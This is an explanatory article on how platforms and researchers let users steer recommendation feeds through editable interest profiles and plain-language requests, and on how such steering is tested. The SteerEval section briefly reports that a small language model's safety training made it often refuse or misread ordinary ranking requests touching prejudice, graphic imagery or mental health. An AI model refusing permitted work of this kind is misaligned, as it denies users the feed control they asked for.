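To build a profile, Meta first selects events from the user's recent activity, favouring a spread of topics so that one busy evening doesn't dominate the profile, and groups related events. A language model then generates candidate interests. Meta trained a small model for this task and compared its output with lists that users had confirmed and completed. About 81 per cent of the model's first ten interests matched the user's list, but those ten covered only 29 per cent of the list. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the first ten and clearly better over the whole profile.

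A fluent phrase may still be wrong about the user's interests, so the system checks each candidate against the user's history, a step Guo and colleagues call grounding. It looks for supporting events by comparing content and by using patterns in what people engage with together. It then drops interests with too few supporting events. It treats two phrases supported by largely the same events as near-duplicates for that user, even if they would be distinct for someone else. It orders the interests partly by the kind and recency of their supporting events.

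How many events should an interest need? Guo and colleagues compared the surviving interests with a reference profile written by a language model. Precision is the share of surviving interests that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference interests that survive. The last column of this table follows roughly from the other two:

| Minimum supporting events | Precision | Recall | Wrong entries kept per 100 reference interests |
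| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 20 |
| One | 74.5% | 41.5% | 14 |
| Three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 8 |

Requiring one event seems worthwhile, since it removes about six wrong entries and five right ones. Raising the minimum from one to three removes another six wrong entries, but also about 13 right ones. Meta chose three, prioritizing precision in what it displays. That makes sense if people mind a false statement about themselves more than an omission, which they can fill in. But a strict minimum can exclude interests that are new or that a person rarely acts on. Someone who cares deeply about chess but watches only two chess videos a year would have to add it by hand.

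After these checks, the system applies policy filters, including one for sensitive subjects, and shows the user a ranked selection of interests. Inferred interests can expire as the supporting events age. The user can add an interest, promote an existing one, or suppress one. An added interest needs no supporting events because it isn't a claim about past behaviour, but the policy filters can still reject it with an error message. Meta stores these edits separately so later inferences can't overwrite them.

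### What people made of their profiles

Guo and colleagues collected 7,261 ratings of displayed interests from 393 users, who judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. They also recorded why people rejected the rest:

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
| --- | --- |
| Viewed such content without personal interest | 41% |
| Interest was transient | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
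| Other | about 9% |

In the two most common cases, which make up 70 per cent of rejections, the profile entry had a real basis. The person had watched the videos, or had been interested for a while. Requiring more supporting events wouldn't have exposed the error. The reader with the sick friend, for example, clicked dozens of times during two weeks of worry, easily enough to pass a three-event minimum. Grounding can show that behaviour supports an entry, but only the user can say whether they want what it describes.

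The 88.5 per cent is encouraging, but people rated only the interests they were shown. The figure doesn't count missing interests, and the low recall suggests there were many. The company that built the system also ran the review. An accurate entry may also be unwelcome, as when a dieter agrees that "cake decorating" is accurate but might still delete it. For steering, it would be useful to know how many of the accurate entries people wanted to keep.

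### "Your Algorithm" on Instagram and Facebook

Instagram presents these profiles to users as Your Algorithm. It began a limited test of the feature in October 2025. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature on 10 December for Reels, the app's short videos, in the United States. By the time Instagram added it to the Explore page on 15 April 2026, it was available worldwide in English. Instagram added it to the main feed on 10 June. A change made in Reels, Explore or the main feed applies to all three.

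On Instagram Reels, the user taps an icon of two lines with hearts and sees a summary written by AI. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives an example: "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding." Below it is a list of topics. According to Social Media Today, tapping a topic brings up examples of the videos it covers, which helps when the label is as vague as "creativity". People can type in topics they want more or less of, and share their interest profile with friends. On Explore, they can add or remove interests in a row of topics at the top of the page.

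Instagram now adds a label, such as "From Running", to posts it recommends because of an interest in the user's profile. Tapping the label brings up related posts or lets the user change the preference. Users can therefore correct an interest when they see a post they dislike, instead of having to remember the post and find the interest behind it in settings.

Facebook introduced a plain-language version for its main feed and Reels on 13 October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). People can add or remove topics and describe what they like to a chatbot. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". Someone who rejects a hospital documentary could then explain that they want to avoid illness but don't mind documentaries. Facebook says recommendations change in real time.

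### What the profile leaves out

Social Media Today said that Your Algorithm would give people "at least the illusion" of influence over their feeds. The suspicion is reasonable, because a language model can write a convincing description of someone's tastes from their viewing history even if the recommender never uses it. People would rate a good description just as highly if it had no connection to their feed, so accuracy ratings can't show whether the recommender uses it.

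A better test is to change the profile's words and hold everything else fixed. Öncel and colleagues did this with simulated edits, and in Meta's randomised experiments, edits to real profiles changed what Instagram delivered. The profile therefore has some effect, but it may not account for most of what a person sees.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the profile an authoritative layer within the recommender and "not a claim that the system's entire latent state is visible". Much of that state is hidden. Users see only a selection of the interests that the system uses to fetch posts, and the system mixes those posts with candidates from the ordinary recommender, which still learns from behaviour in its own way. The grounding step linked only 54 per cent of the events in people's histories to any interest it kept, and the ordinary recommender can still learn from the rest.

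The interest named in a post's label may also not be the reason the post appeared. CLEAR records where a post came from separately from which interest it matches, so a running video that the ordinary recommender found can still count towards "Running". If Instagram's labels use that match, "From Running" only means that the post is about running.

Returning to the rule that Radlinski and colleagues proposed would close these gaps, because the text would be the only information about the user that the recommender used. Recommendations would probably get worse, at least for things like music that are hard to put into words. Users might also misjudge how their words affect recommendations, as with the profile in which "dislikes horror" failed to reduce horror.

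Seeing only part of the system seems good enough for someone who wants to fix a particular fault, as long as the edit works and the hidden part doesn't bring the fault back. It is much less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a company has inferred about them. The reader with the sick friend might open Your Algorithm, find no mention of the disease and feel relieved. But the entry could be missing because the system never inferred the interest, ranked other interests higher, or filtered it out as a sensitive subject. In each case, the ordinary recommender could still be using the two weeks of clicks.

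## Requests in plain language and how they change a ranking

An editable profile describes someone's interests over months. People can also make requests in ordinary language, such as "fewer disaster videos", without looking at what the system has inferred about them. The reader with the sick friend could type "I've seen enough about this illness" without editing the profile. Turning that sentence into a new ranking of posts is difficult.

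### One sentence, many items

A ranking model takes one user and one item and predicts, say, whether that user will like that post. A request such as "I want to see posts that are funny and witty but not mean" doesn't name an item and could apply to millions of posts, including some that nobody has written yet. Carroll and colleagues, who give this example, call this a "type mismatch" between conversational systems and traditional recommenders.

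The predictions that platforms already make don't capture what users say they want. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared posts on a Meta platform that matched users' stated wishes with posts that did not, using the predicted chance that the user would press "Show Less". The 90th percentile of that prediction, the value that a tenth of posts exceed, was slightly higher for the matching posts (0.208) than for the others (0.199).

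Some requests describe the feed as a whole. A user who asks for "fewer disaster videos" wants them to make up a smaller share of the feed, and no single video can meet or violate that request. A system that scores items one at a time can rank every disaster video lower but has no direct way to count how many remain. Carroll and colleagues leave requests such as "half of type X, half of type Y" to future work.

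Designers have tried three ways of turning a plain-language request into recommendations. A language model can read a short list of posts and reorder it, an agent can translate the request into calls to filters and other tools, or a trained model can score every available item against the request.

### Re-ranking a short list

*Bonsai* (2025) describes a system in which people write down what they want to see always, more often or less often. A language model compares each post with these preferences and outputs "no", or "yes" with a priority score. A perfect match gets 10 if the user always wants to see such posts, and 6 or 7 if they want to see them more often. The model is instructed to include posts that match no preference, to keep the feed varied, and to drop "less often" posts unless they are particularly relevant or good, so "less often" means something close to "hardly ever".

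Because the model reads the post and the request together, it can in principle tell a witty post from a mean one. But processing many full posts is slow and expensive. *Polarization by Default* (2026), a study of bias in how language models rank posts, gave the models 100 posts at a time and cut each one to 200 characters to avoid prompts that could have required tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model that sees only the start of a post would miss that a joke turns nasty in its last line if that line had been cut.

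Ranking posts takes less computation when the list of qualities is fixed in advance. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and others that classifies posts by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. People can re-rank their feeds by the values they choose from this list, but they can't add others.

Researchers outside a platform can also re-rank only what the platform sends them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit, but did not use requests. Its browser extension fetched the first 50 to 100 posts or comments and sent their text to the researchers' server. Unlike earlier extensions, it could add posts from elsewhere.

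### Translating a request into tools

*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents RecBot, a system from Alibaba and two Chinese universities that runs on the homepage of a large shopping platform. RecBot has two agents, which are language models that can call other programs. The parser interprets the user's request, and the planner chooses the tools.

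Suppose a shopper types "shoes under $50, no leather, good for hiking and not too flashy". The parser separates what the shopper wants from what they want to avoid. It also separates hard constraints, which a program can check against an item's listed attributes, from soft ones, which need interpretation. The price and the leather are hard constraints, and "hiking" and "flashy" are soft. The planner then calls up to four tools:

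1. The filter removes every item that breaks a hard constraint.
2. The matcher scores the remaining items for hiking, combining the similarity of the texts with a prediction from the shopper's own history.
3. The attenuator gives each item a penalty proportional to its similarity to "flashy".
4. The aggregator adds the results and ranks the items.

With a penalty strength of 0.5, a bright shoe that scores 0.7 for hiking and 0.6 for flashiness gets a final score of 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. A plainer shoe that scores 0.6 for hiking and 0.1 for flashiness gets 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it ranks first.

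The filter is as dependable as a keyword filter if the parser has understood the request. But it works only where items have reliable attributes, such as the price and material that shops list. Posts on a social feed aren't labelled by whether they are mean, so a recommender there would rely mostly on the matcher and the attenuator, which depend heavily on text similarity.

In offline tests, Tang and colleagues had a language model play a shopper looking for one product, which a real user had gone on to choose. After a single message, the best version of RecBot placed that product in its top five in 39 per cent of trials on data from Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, compared with 14 per cent for ranking by text similarity alone. Real shoppers seldom have one exact product in mind, so these figures overstate how well any system that follows descriptions would work for them. In conversations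 of up to five rounds, the success rate was 41 per cent, but it fell to 23 per cent when the simulated shopper switched to a different product in the third round. Part of that drop must come from having fewer rounds left.

A three-month live experiment found small gains. Negative feedback fell by 0.71 per cent, the range of product categories people clicked on widened by 1.44 per cent, and the value of sales rose by 1.40 per cent. The sales figure suggests that a shop can take requests without losing money, though it doesn't measure how often people got what they asked for. About 57 per cent of users' commands were negative, so a system that handled only "more of this" would miss most of them.

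### CTRL-Rec: scoring every item against the request

CTRL-Rec, the method of Carroll and colleagues, adds the request to the weighted sum that platforms already use:

score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request and base is the ordinary score. The term v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given r, and w is the weight on that estimate.

Take posts A and B from the earlier example, with base scores of 0.40 and 0.25. Suppose post A attracts comments because it starts arguments, and the user asks for calmer posts, so that v is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With a weight of 0.5:

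| | Base score | v | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |
| Post B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 |

B now comes first. The two posts tie when 0.40 + 0.1w = 0.25 + 0.9w, which gives a weight of w = 0.1875. Below that weight, the request still raises B's score, but A stays on top and the user sees no difference. Whoever sets the weight decides whether a request has a visible effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set this weight.

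Carroll and colleagues use a language model's judgments only for training, because querying the model to find v for every request would be impractical. With a billion items, asking about each one would take a billion queries per request, and asking for all the ratings in one query would require an impossibly long prompt.

They used MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One language model wrote requests that real users in the collection might plausibly make, including passing moods, standing rules, aspirations and logical filters such as "Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies". Another wrote a summary of each film. A third, Llama 3.1 70B, rated how well randomly chosen films matched each request on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than taking the most likely score. If the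 model gave 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the rating was 4.5. This produced 220,000 training examples.

The next step is distillation, which means training a faster model to reproduce a slower one's answers. Carroll and colleagues train two embedding models. One, f, represents the user and the request together, and the other, g, represents an item. Multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results approximates the language model's judgment:

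v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

If the embedding of "calmer posts" were (0.9, 0.1), post A's were (0, 1) and post B's were (1, 0), the dot products would be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, as in the table. Real embeddings contain many more numbers.

As with Instagram's retrieval, the system can compute item embeddings in advance, so each request needs only one new embedding, which the system multiplies by the stored ones. Carroll and colleagues estimate that for ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, this takes at least 100 million times less computing than having a language model judge every item.

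This is fast enough for a request to affect which items are retrieved as well as their final order. The tradeoff is that the language model never rereads an item with the request in view, so the item's embedding has to contain whatever people might later ask about. One sample request, "Movies with inclement weather", returned *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*, but also *The Ghost and the Darkness*, a film about man-eating lions.

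### How far CTRL-Rec can move a feed

Carroll and colleagues ran a reachability experiment to test how much control the method offers, measuring how close a user could bring their recommendations to a chosen target. They drew random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's ten recommendations resemble the second user's.

They first tried filters for genre and decade, choosing the combination that came closest to the target. They then let a language model add requests. It compared the current recommendations with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times from each starting set of filters. They kept the best attempt. They measured closeness by averaging the embeddings of the ten films in each list and comparing the averages.

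Filters alone closed most of the gap between pairs of users with very different recommendations. Requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45 per cent for these distant pairs and by about 30 per cent for close ones. The two users' lists also generally shared more films, with one exception among the distant pairs.

This is an estimate of what the controls permit, because the language model could see the target list, while a real person has only a rough idea of what they want. Averages can also be misleading, because two lists with similar averages may contain quite different films.

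### The Letterboxd study

The human test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus CTRL-Rec, in varying order. The recommendations started from each person's ratings. Participants could mark a film "Interested" or "Watched", and afterwards they rated each version from 1 to 7.

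| Measure | With requests | Filters only | q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.039 |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.039 |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.268 |
| Found the filters valuable | 4.2 | 6.1 | 0.006 |
| Share marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | 0.308 |
| Share marked "Watched" | 5% | 15% | 0.027 |

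The clearest result is that participants could describe what they wanted in their own words. One knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't assign it to a genre. Another asked for films to enjoy with his partner, a preference his own ratings wouldn't show. A third wrote a detailed request, then decided to make it vaguer: "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want."

Recommending fewer films that people had already seen helps in practice, because a film somebody watched last year may fit their taste perfectly and still be a useless suggestion.

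The gains in control and satisfaction are less certain. Their unadjusted p-values were both 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and participants knew which version had the new feature. The alternative was also weak because it offered only genres and decades. A comparison with an editable profile or a list of specific topics would better show the value of free text.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved satisfaction "without reducing engagement", but the data don't establish the claim about engagement. The share of films marked "Interested" was slightly higher with requests, but the difference among 19 people was not significant and is compatible with a real loss or a real gain. Marking a film "Interested" also records an intention to watch it, whereas a platform cares about what people watched and whether they returned.

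The participants were unusual too. The researchers recruited them through social media, university Slack channels and personal connections, and their average age was 27. Film enthusiasts have the vocabulary to describe what they like, which many people lack. The films were also mostly well known, so they were probably in the language models' training data. The models could therefore summarise them from little more than a title, which they could not do for a newly uploaded video.

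The study also provides little evidence about how to balance requests against engagement, because it gave the request a weight of 0.995. Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films twice, once by engagement and once by fit with the request, and then combined the two positions. This gave better results than combining raw scores, as in the example of posts A and B. If the weights add up to 1, as their description suggests, engagement had a weight of 0.005, and one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. With about 87,000 films, going from last to first for engagement would be worth about 440 places in the request ranking. Such a heavy weight on the request may suit someone choosing tonight's film, but a social platform would be unlikely to give one sentence so much influence over everything a person sees, and the study did not test weights that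 a platform might accept.

### "Shape Your Feed"

Xu and colleagues combine an agent with a re-ranker at the scale of a Meta platform. People can give instructions through one-tap buttons on a post, on a settings page that accepts free text, or by speaking or writing to Meta's AI assistant. A language model turns these instructions into a text profile of interests and dislikes. When a new interest appears, the system searches for matching items in the background and stores them until the person next opens the feed. A new dislike doesn't trigger this search, although Meta also uses the profile in its ordinary retrieval.

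A smaller language model, Llama 3 8B, then scores the candidates against the profile, all in one pass. Posts that match an interest get a positive score and posts that match a dislike get a negative one. The system deletes posts below a threshold and ranks the rest:

final score = α · (fit with the profile) + (1 − α) · (predicted engagement)

The deletion step is an important difference from CTRL-Rec's sum, in which a high enough engagement prediction can outweigh any request.

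Meta trained the scoring model on labels from larger language models and then on pairs of better and worse judgments, some of which came from users' own reactions. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the model was right 95.8 per cent of the time. Few posts matched anyone's interests, however, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, going by the published figures. Of the posts the trained model labelled as matches, 76 per cent were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the true matches. Scoring takes about a third of a second, but Xu and colleagues report that it adds only 0.043 per cent to the delay on the critical path because much of the work runs in parallel.

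The live test ran for several months among adults in the United States and Canada. It compared the ordinary feed with the full system, and also with a version that had the new buttons but did nothing with the answers:

| Change from the ordinary feed | Buttons only | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Viewing in new areas of interest | −0.03% | +0.16% |

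Only the full system's changes were statistically significant. The middle column shows that better buttons alone didn't change how often people complained, so the improvement came from acting on their answers. The improvement was small, at 27 fewer dislikes in every thousand.

However, people in this experiment could use only the one-tap buttons. A language model wrote options for each post, such as a narrower topic or a style to object to, and people chose these over fixed options such as "spam" about three times out of four. The result supports the re-ranking and the use of specific feedback, but the experiment did not test the effect of free text on a live Meta feed. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that people who rarely give instructions will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

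### Dear Algo on Threads

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a request feature for Threads, its text-based social network, on 11 February. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, such as posts about podcasts. The request affects their feed for three days. Meta suggests using it to follow a live basketball game or avoid posts about a television show they haven't caught up on. The feature launched first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

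Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds, which helps those who don't know how to word one. But because requests are public, people won't make many of the ones they'd want to. The reader with the sick friend would have to tell everyone on Threads about the illness to see fewer posts about it.

The advertising trade site PPC Land noted at the launch that Meta had not disclosed how much weight a request gets relative to other signals, or what happens when two requests conflict. Without knowing the weight, a user whose feed barely changes can't tell whether the system interpreted the request incorrectly, or correctly but with too little weight, as happens with post B when the weight is below 0.1875. Meta's announcement also included no test results.

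### YouTube's custom feeds

YouTube keeps requests apart from its main feed. In 2025 it ran a test in which some users told a chatbot what they wanted, and on 27 May 2026 it launched an experimental feature called "Your custom feed" (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). The viewer types a description, and YouTube builds a separate feed that stays at the top of the Home page and refreshes with new videos. Each account could have one custom feed until 22 October, when YouTube raised the limit to three, or eight for Premium members (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feature is available only in English in the United States.

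One of YouTube's examples is "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes". A program can check the time limit but not the mood, as with the shopper's request for cheap shoes that aren't flashy. YouTube has not explained how it processes either part. An early commenter quoted in PPC Land's *youtube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* complained of irrelevant suggestions that ignored their history.

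A separate feed avoids the problem of choosing how much weight to give a request, because the request can dominate one page without changing the other. Such a feed is closer to a saved search than to steering as Carroll and colleagues understand it. The reader with the sick friend could open a custom feed about gardening, but Home would still show the illness videos.

Videos watched in a custom feed enter the viewer's history and may influence the main recommendations. Someone who watches enough gardening videos there may see more of them on Home, even though the written request applied only to the custom feed. YouTube also requires viewers to keep their watch and search history on to use custom feeds, so a person who has turned it off to stop YouTube learning from their behaviour can't give it a written description instead.

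## Testing whether a feed does what it is told

A request such as "fewer disaster videos" can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Four questions need separate tests:

- Does the ranking move, so that disaster videos come lower than before?
- When someone asks for more of a subject, does any of it arrive on the screen?
- Does unwanted content stay away, the next day and a month later?
- Does the rest of the feed stay as good as it was?

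If someone asks for fewer disaster videos, moving one from third place to tenth changes the ranking, but they will still see it as they scroll. A feed that hides every disaster video might also hide a local flood warning. Researchers can use a public film dataset to test whether a request changes the ranking, but they need a live feed to test properly whether people see fewer unwanted videos without missing ones they need.

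### How far a request moves a ranking

Zhou and colleagues designed SteerEval to measure movement, using a statistic called AUC. They pair each film that has the requested topic with each film that doesn't, and AUC is the share of these pairs in which the film with the topic ranks higher. It is 1 if all the films with the topic come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random.

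Suppose a list contains two horror films and two comedies, which makes four pairs, and the user asks for less horror:

| | Order of the films | Pairs with the horror film higher | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | horror, comedy, horror, comedy | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| After | horror, comedy, comedy, horror | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

AUC has dropped by 0.25, as it should, but a horror film is still at the top. AUC gives every position equal weight, whereas a person mostly sees the first few.

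In SteerEval, a language model wrote a paragraph about each user's taste, based on 50 films they had rated. The researchers added a sentence to this paragraph saying that the user wanted, or did not want, a certain topic. The model then predicted the user's rating for each of 100 films, half of which had the topic. The 94 topics were 19 genres and 75 trigger warnings, which are crowd-sourced labels for things some viewers want to avoid, such as the death of a dog. With ten users per topic, this made 940 scenarios in which the user wanted the topic and 940 in which they did not.

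AUC rose by 0.0476 on average when the profile included a request for more of a topic, and fell by 0.0266 when it included a request for less. Both changes are statistically significant, but so small that few people would notice them. With 50 films that had the topic and 50 that didn't, the average film with the topic moved up past 2.4 of the others, or down past 1.3. Requests for more moved 89 of the 94 topics in the right direction, and requests for less moved 76.

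The strength of the wording made little difference. Asking for "only" a topic raised AUC by 0.0569, compared with 0.0471 for "more", although the two requests should produce very different lists. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, with changes of +0.0589 and −0.0379. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rewrite removes old statements that contradict the new one.

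Genres moved more than three times as far as trigger warnings. The model saw only each film's title and a short description, which seldom mentions that a dog dies. To test whether missing information was the problem, the researchers added a statement to each description saying whether the topic applied:

| Change in AUC | "More" | "More", answer stated | "Less" | "Less", answer stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
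| Genres | +0.110 | +0.166 | −0.065 | −0.150 |
| Trigger warnings | +0.032 | +0.121 | −0.017 | −0.172 |

For trigger warnings, the effect of asking for less grew tenfold. The model had often failed to lower these films because it lacked information about which ones the request applied to. A service could therefore improve steering by describing its items better. Even with the labels, though, the model moved the average unwanted film down past only about nine of the 50 others. A simple filter using the same labels would have put every unwanted film at the bottom.

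Because of its safety training, the model also often refused or misread requests involving prejudice, graphic imagery or some mental health subjects, especially requests to see more of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore left out 53 trigger warnings.

SteerEval used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, without further training for the task. Its results are a poor guide to what a larger, newer model could do, particularly with requests to see less of something.

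### Why asking for less can bring more

Zhou and colleagues also tested a faster ranker, which compares the embedding of the profile with that of each film's description. It did better than the language model when users asked for more of a topic in their profiles, raising AUC by 0.0636. But AUC also rose, by 0.0473, when they asked for less of a topic, so they got more of it instead.

This is probably because an embedding mostly represents what a text is about, and "does not want horror" is about horror. Suppose one number in the profile's embedding represents horror. It might be 0.1 if the profile never mentions horror, 0.8 if the user loves it and 0.6 if the user doesn't want it. That number is also high for a horror film, so the film matches the profile better after the complaint than before. CTRL-Rec compares embeddings too, but its training included requests with exclusions, so it may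 not have this fault.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), a paper on search engines, measured the problem more directly. It used pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a system passes only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time. Most embedding models did worse, because a model that ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries and so gets one wrong.

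| System | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | 22.6% |
| Best embedding model tested (GritLM) | 39.0% |
| Small Llama 3.1, reading query and documents together | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, reading query and documents together | 70.1% |
| o3-mini, reading query and documents together | 77.3% |

Larger language models handled negation far better than a small Llama model of the kind used in SteerEval. Even the best of those larger models are now old, so SteerEval probably understates how well a current model could follow a request to see less of something. But using a language model to process every item alongside the request takes too much computation for a large recommender.

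A cheaper remedy is to extract the unwanted subject from the request and subtract its influence. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, had a language model name the excluded subject and then scored each document as follows:

score(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, x)

Here d is the document, q is the full query, x is the excluded subject and s is the similarity between two embeddings. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. RecBot's attenuator, which moved the flashy shoes down the ranking, works on the same principle.

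The researchers tried this on 3,452 queries that each excluded something. Without a penalty, four embedding models put the excluded document in the top five between 73 and 89 per cent of the time. With β at 0.3, that fell to between 39 and 54 per cent, and the models found the right document almost as often as before. With β at 1, excluded documents nearly disappeared, but the models found the right document about 80 per cent of the time, down from about 94.

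Other fixes adjust the scores. *NSFL* (2026) doubles a document's score for the negated query and subtracts its score for the same query without the negation, which amplifies the small difference that a "not" makes. *CoDeR* (2026) found that scoring or penalising documents that break an exclusion kept them further down the list than rewriting the query did.

This kind of penalty can affect the wrong items because it applies to anything that resembles the excluded subject. In the E-SENS tests, it lowered a film's page because the page listed an excluded actor in the cast.

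### From an edit to a video on Instagram

The most detailed public evidence on whether a live feed delivers requested content comes from CLEAR, the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues describe what happens after an edit and report experiments on the main steps.

Suppose a user adds "Painting". The system standardises the wording, checks it against policy and stores the interest. It then looks for painting videos in four ways:

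1. It searches text for the word and for rephrasings suited to this user.
2. It looks up videos whose embeddings are close to that of the interest.
3. If the user has already engaged with painting videos, it finds others that tend to attract the same people.
4. A generative model proposes further candidates.

A topic check discards poor matches, and the rest join the ordinary candidates. Because the user may have no history with painting, these videos would usually rank below videos on familiar subjects. The ranking models raise the painting videos' scores for a while, and the system can reserve a few top positions for them. If the user watches or likes some of them, the ordinary recommender learns from that too.

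Guo and colleagues report "same-day responsiveness" of 79.6 per cent. For each user, they calculated the share of interests added that day that received at least one matching video later the same day. They averaged these shares over users who went on to watch more than ten videos. A user who added four interests and got one matching video for each of three would score 75 per cent. The system's own matching model determines what counts as a match.

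Some matching videos would have arrived anyway, since anyone who adds football will probably see football before long. To find out how much the new machinery contributed, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with more and more of it switched off:

| Part switched off, in this order | Loss in same-day delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Higher ranking scores for added interests | 8.7 points |
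| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filtering of unwanted interests | no measurable change |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 points |

Together these parts added 33.5 points. Guo and colleagues don't publish the share of interests that still received a video with all of them turned off. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests about 46 per cent, though they defined delivery slightly more narrowly in the experiment. If that is roughly right, more than half of the 79.6 per cent would have occurred without these parts. The 33.5-point gain is the better measure of an edit's effect, and it is still large for a live feed.

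The loss measured for each part depends on the order in which Meta removed them. Reserved positions are of little use without painting videos to fill them, so if Meta had switched off the dedicated search first, the loss from the search might have been larger and the losses from the other parts smaller. The result still supports the objection by Carroll and colleagues that re-ranking alone is too limited, because finding more candidates helped even after Meta had removed the ranking boost and the reserved positions.

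Guo and colleagues also checked whether the videos were on topic. A separate AI model judged about 8,000 pairs of videos and interests, examining the videos themselves and not just their captions. Weighted by how often people saw them, 87.2 per cent matched. On 137 examples labelled by people, versions of this judge agreed with the labels 93 to 98 per cent of the time. The 87.2 per cent figure is more credible than the responsiveness figure because the judge plays no part in choosing the videos. But it measures only whether a video is on topic, and someone who asks for painting in the hope of watercolour lessons may not want videos of artists' studios.

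### Keeping unwanted videos away

Outside researchers have mostly tested whether people can remove recommendations they don't want. In the largest audit, *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and each volunteer's group determined which of four signals the button sent to YouTube. In a control group, the button sent nothing.

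The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if its two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, selected with the help of an early machine learning model. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on this experiment, estimates that about 2.3 per cent of all pairs in the control group were bad. Mozilla reported how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with sending no signal.

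Another audit from the same year produced very different figures. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated viewers. Each one watched 40 videos on a single subject, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then performed one action up to 40 times to get rid of it. The right-hand column shows the average fall in that subject's share of the homepage:

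| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share (Liu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" came last in Mozilla's study, at 11 per cent, and first in the simulated one, at 88 per cent, probably because people and programs used it differently. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on any subject and otherwise used YouTube as they liked, perhaps continuing to watch similar videos. The simulated viewers did nothing but repeatedly reject videos on one subject. The 88 per cent therefore indicates what the button can do for somebody very persistent, while an ordinary viewer could expect something closer to 11 per cent. The simulated results are also imprecise, because each combination of subject and action rests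 on 50 homepage recommendations before the action and 50 after it.

"Don't recommend channel" gave similar results in both studies. In the simulations, it removed nearly everything from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same subject still filled 16 to 24 per cent of the homepage. Among Mozilla's volunteers, the share of recommendations from a rejected channel fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. It should arguably have fallen to zero, though some people may have gone back to the channel through search.

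Mozilla and Liu et al. both found that these buttons affect the recommendations beside a playing video less than those on the homepage. Liu et al. found no significant effect beside the video. The playing video is strong evidence of what the viewer wants at that moment, so YouTube may give it more weight than an earlier complaint.

YouTube's spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Android Central that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. She also said the study didn't account for how YouTube's systems work. If "Not interested" is not meant to remove a topic, Mozilla tested it against a standard that YouTube never set. But viewers can't tell from the label what the button is meant to do, and someone who rejects a gruesome war video would reasonably expect to see fewer videos like it.

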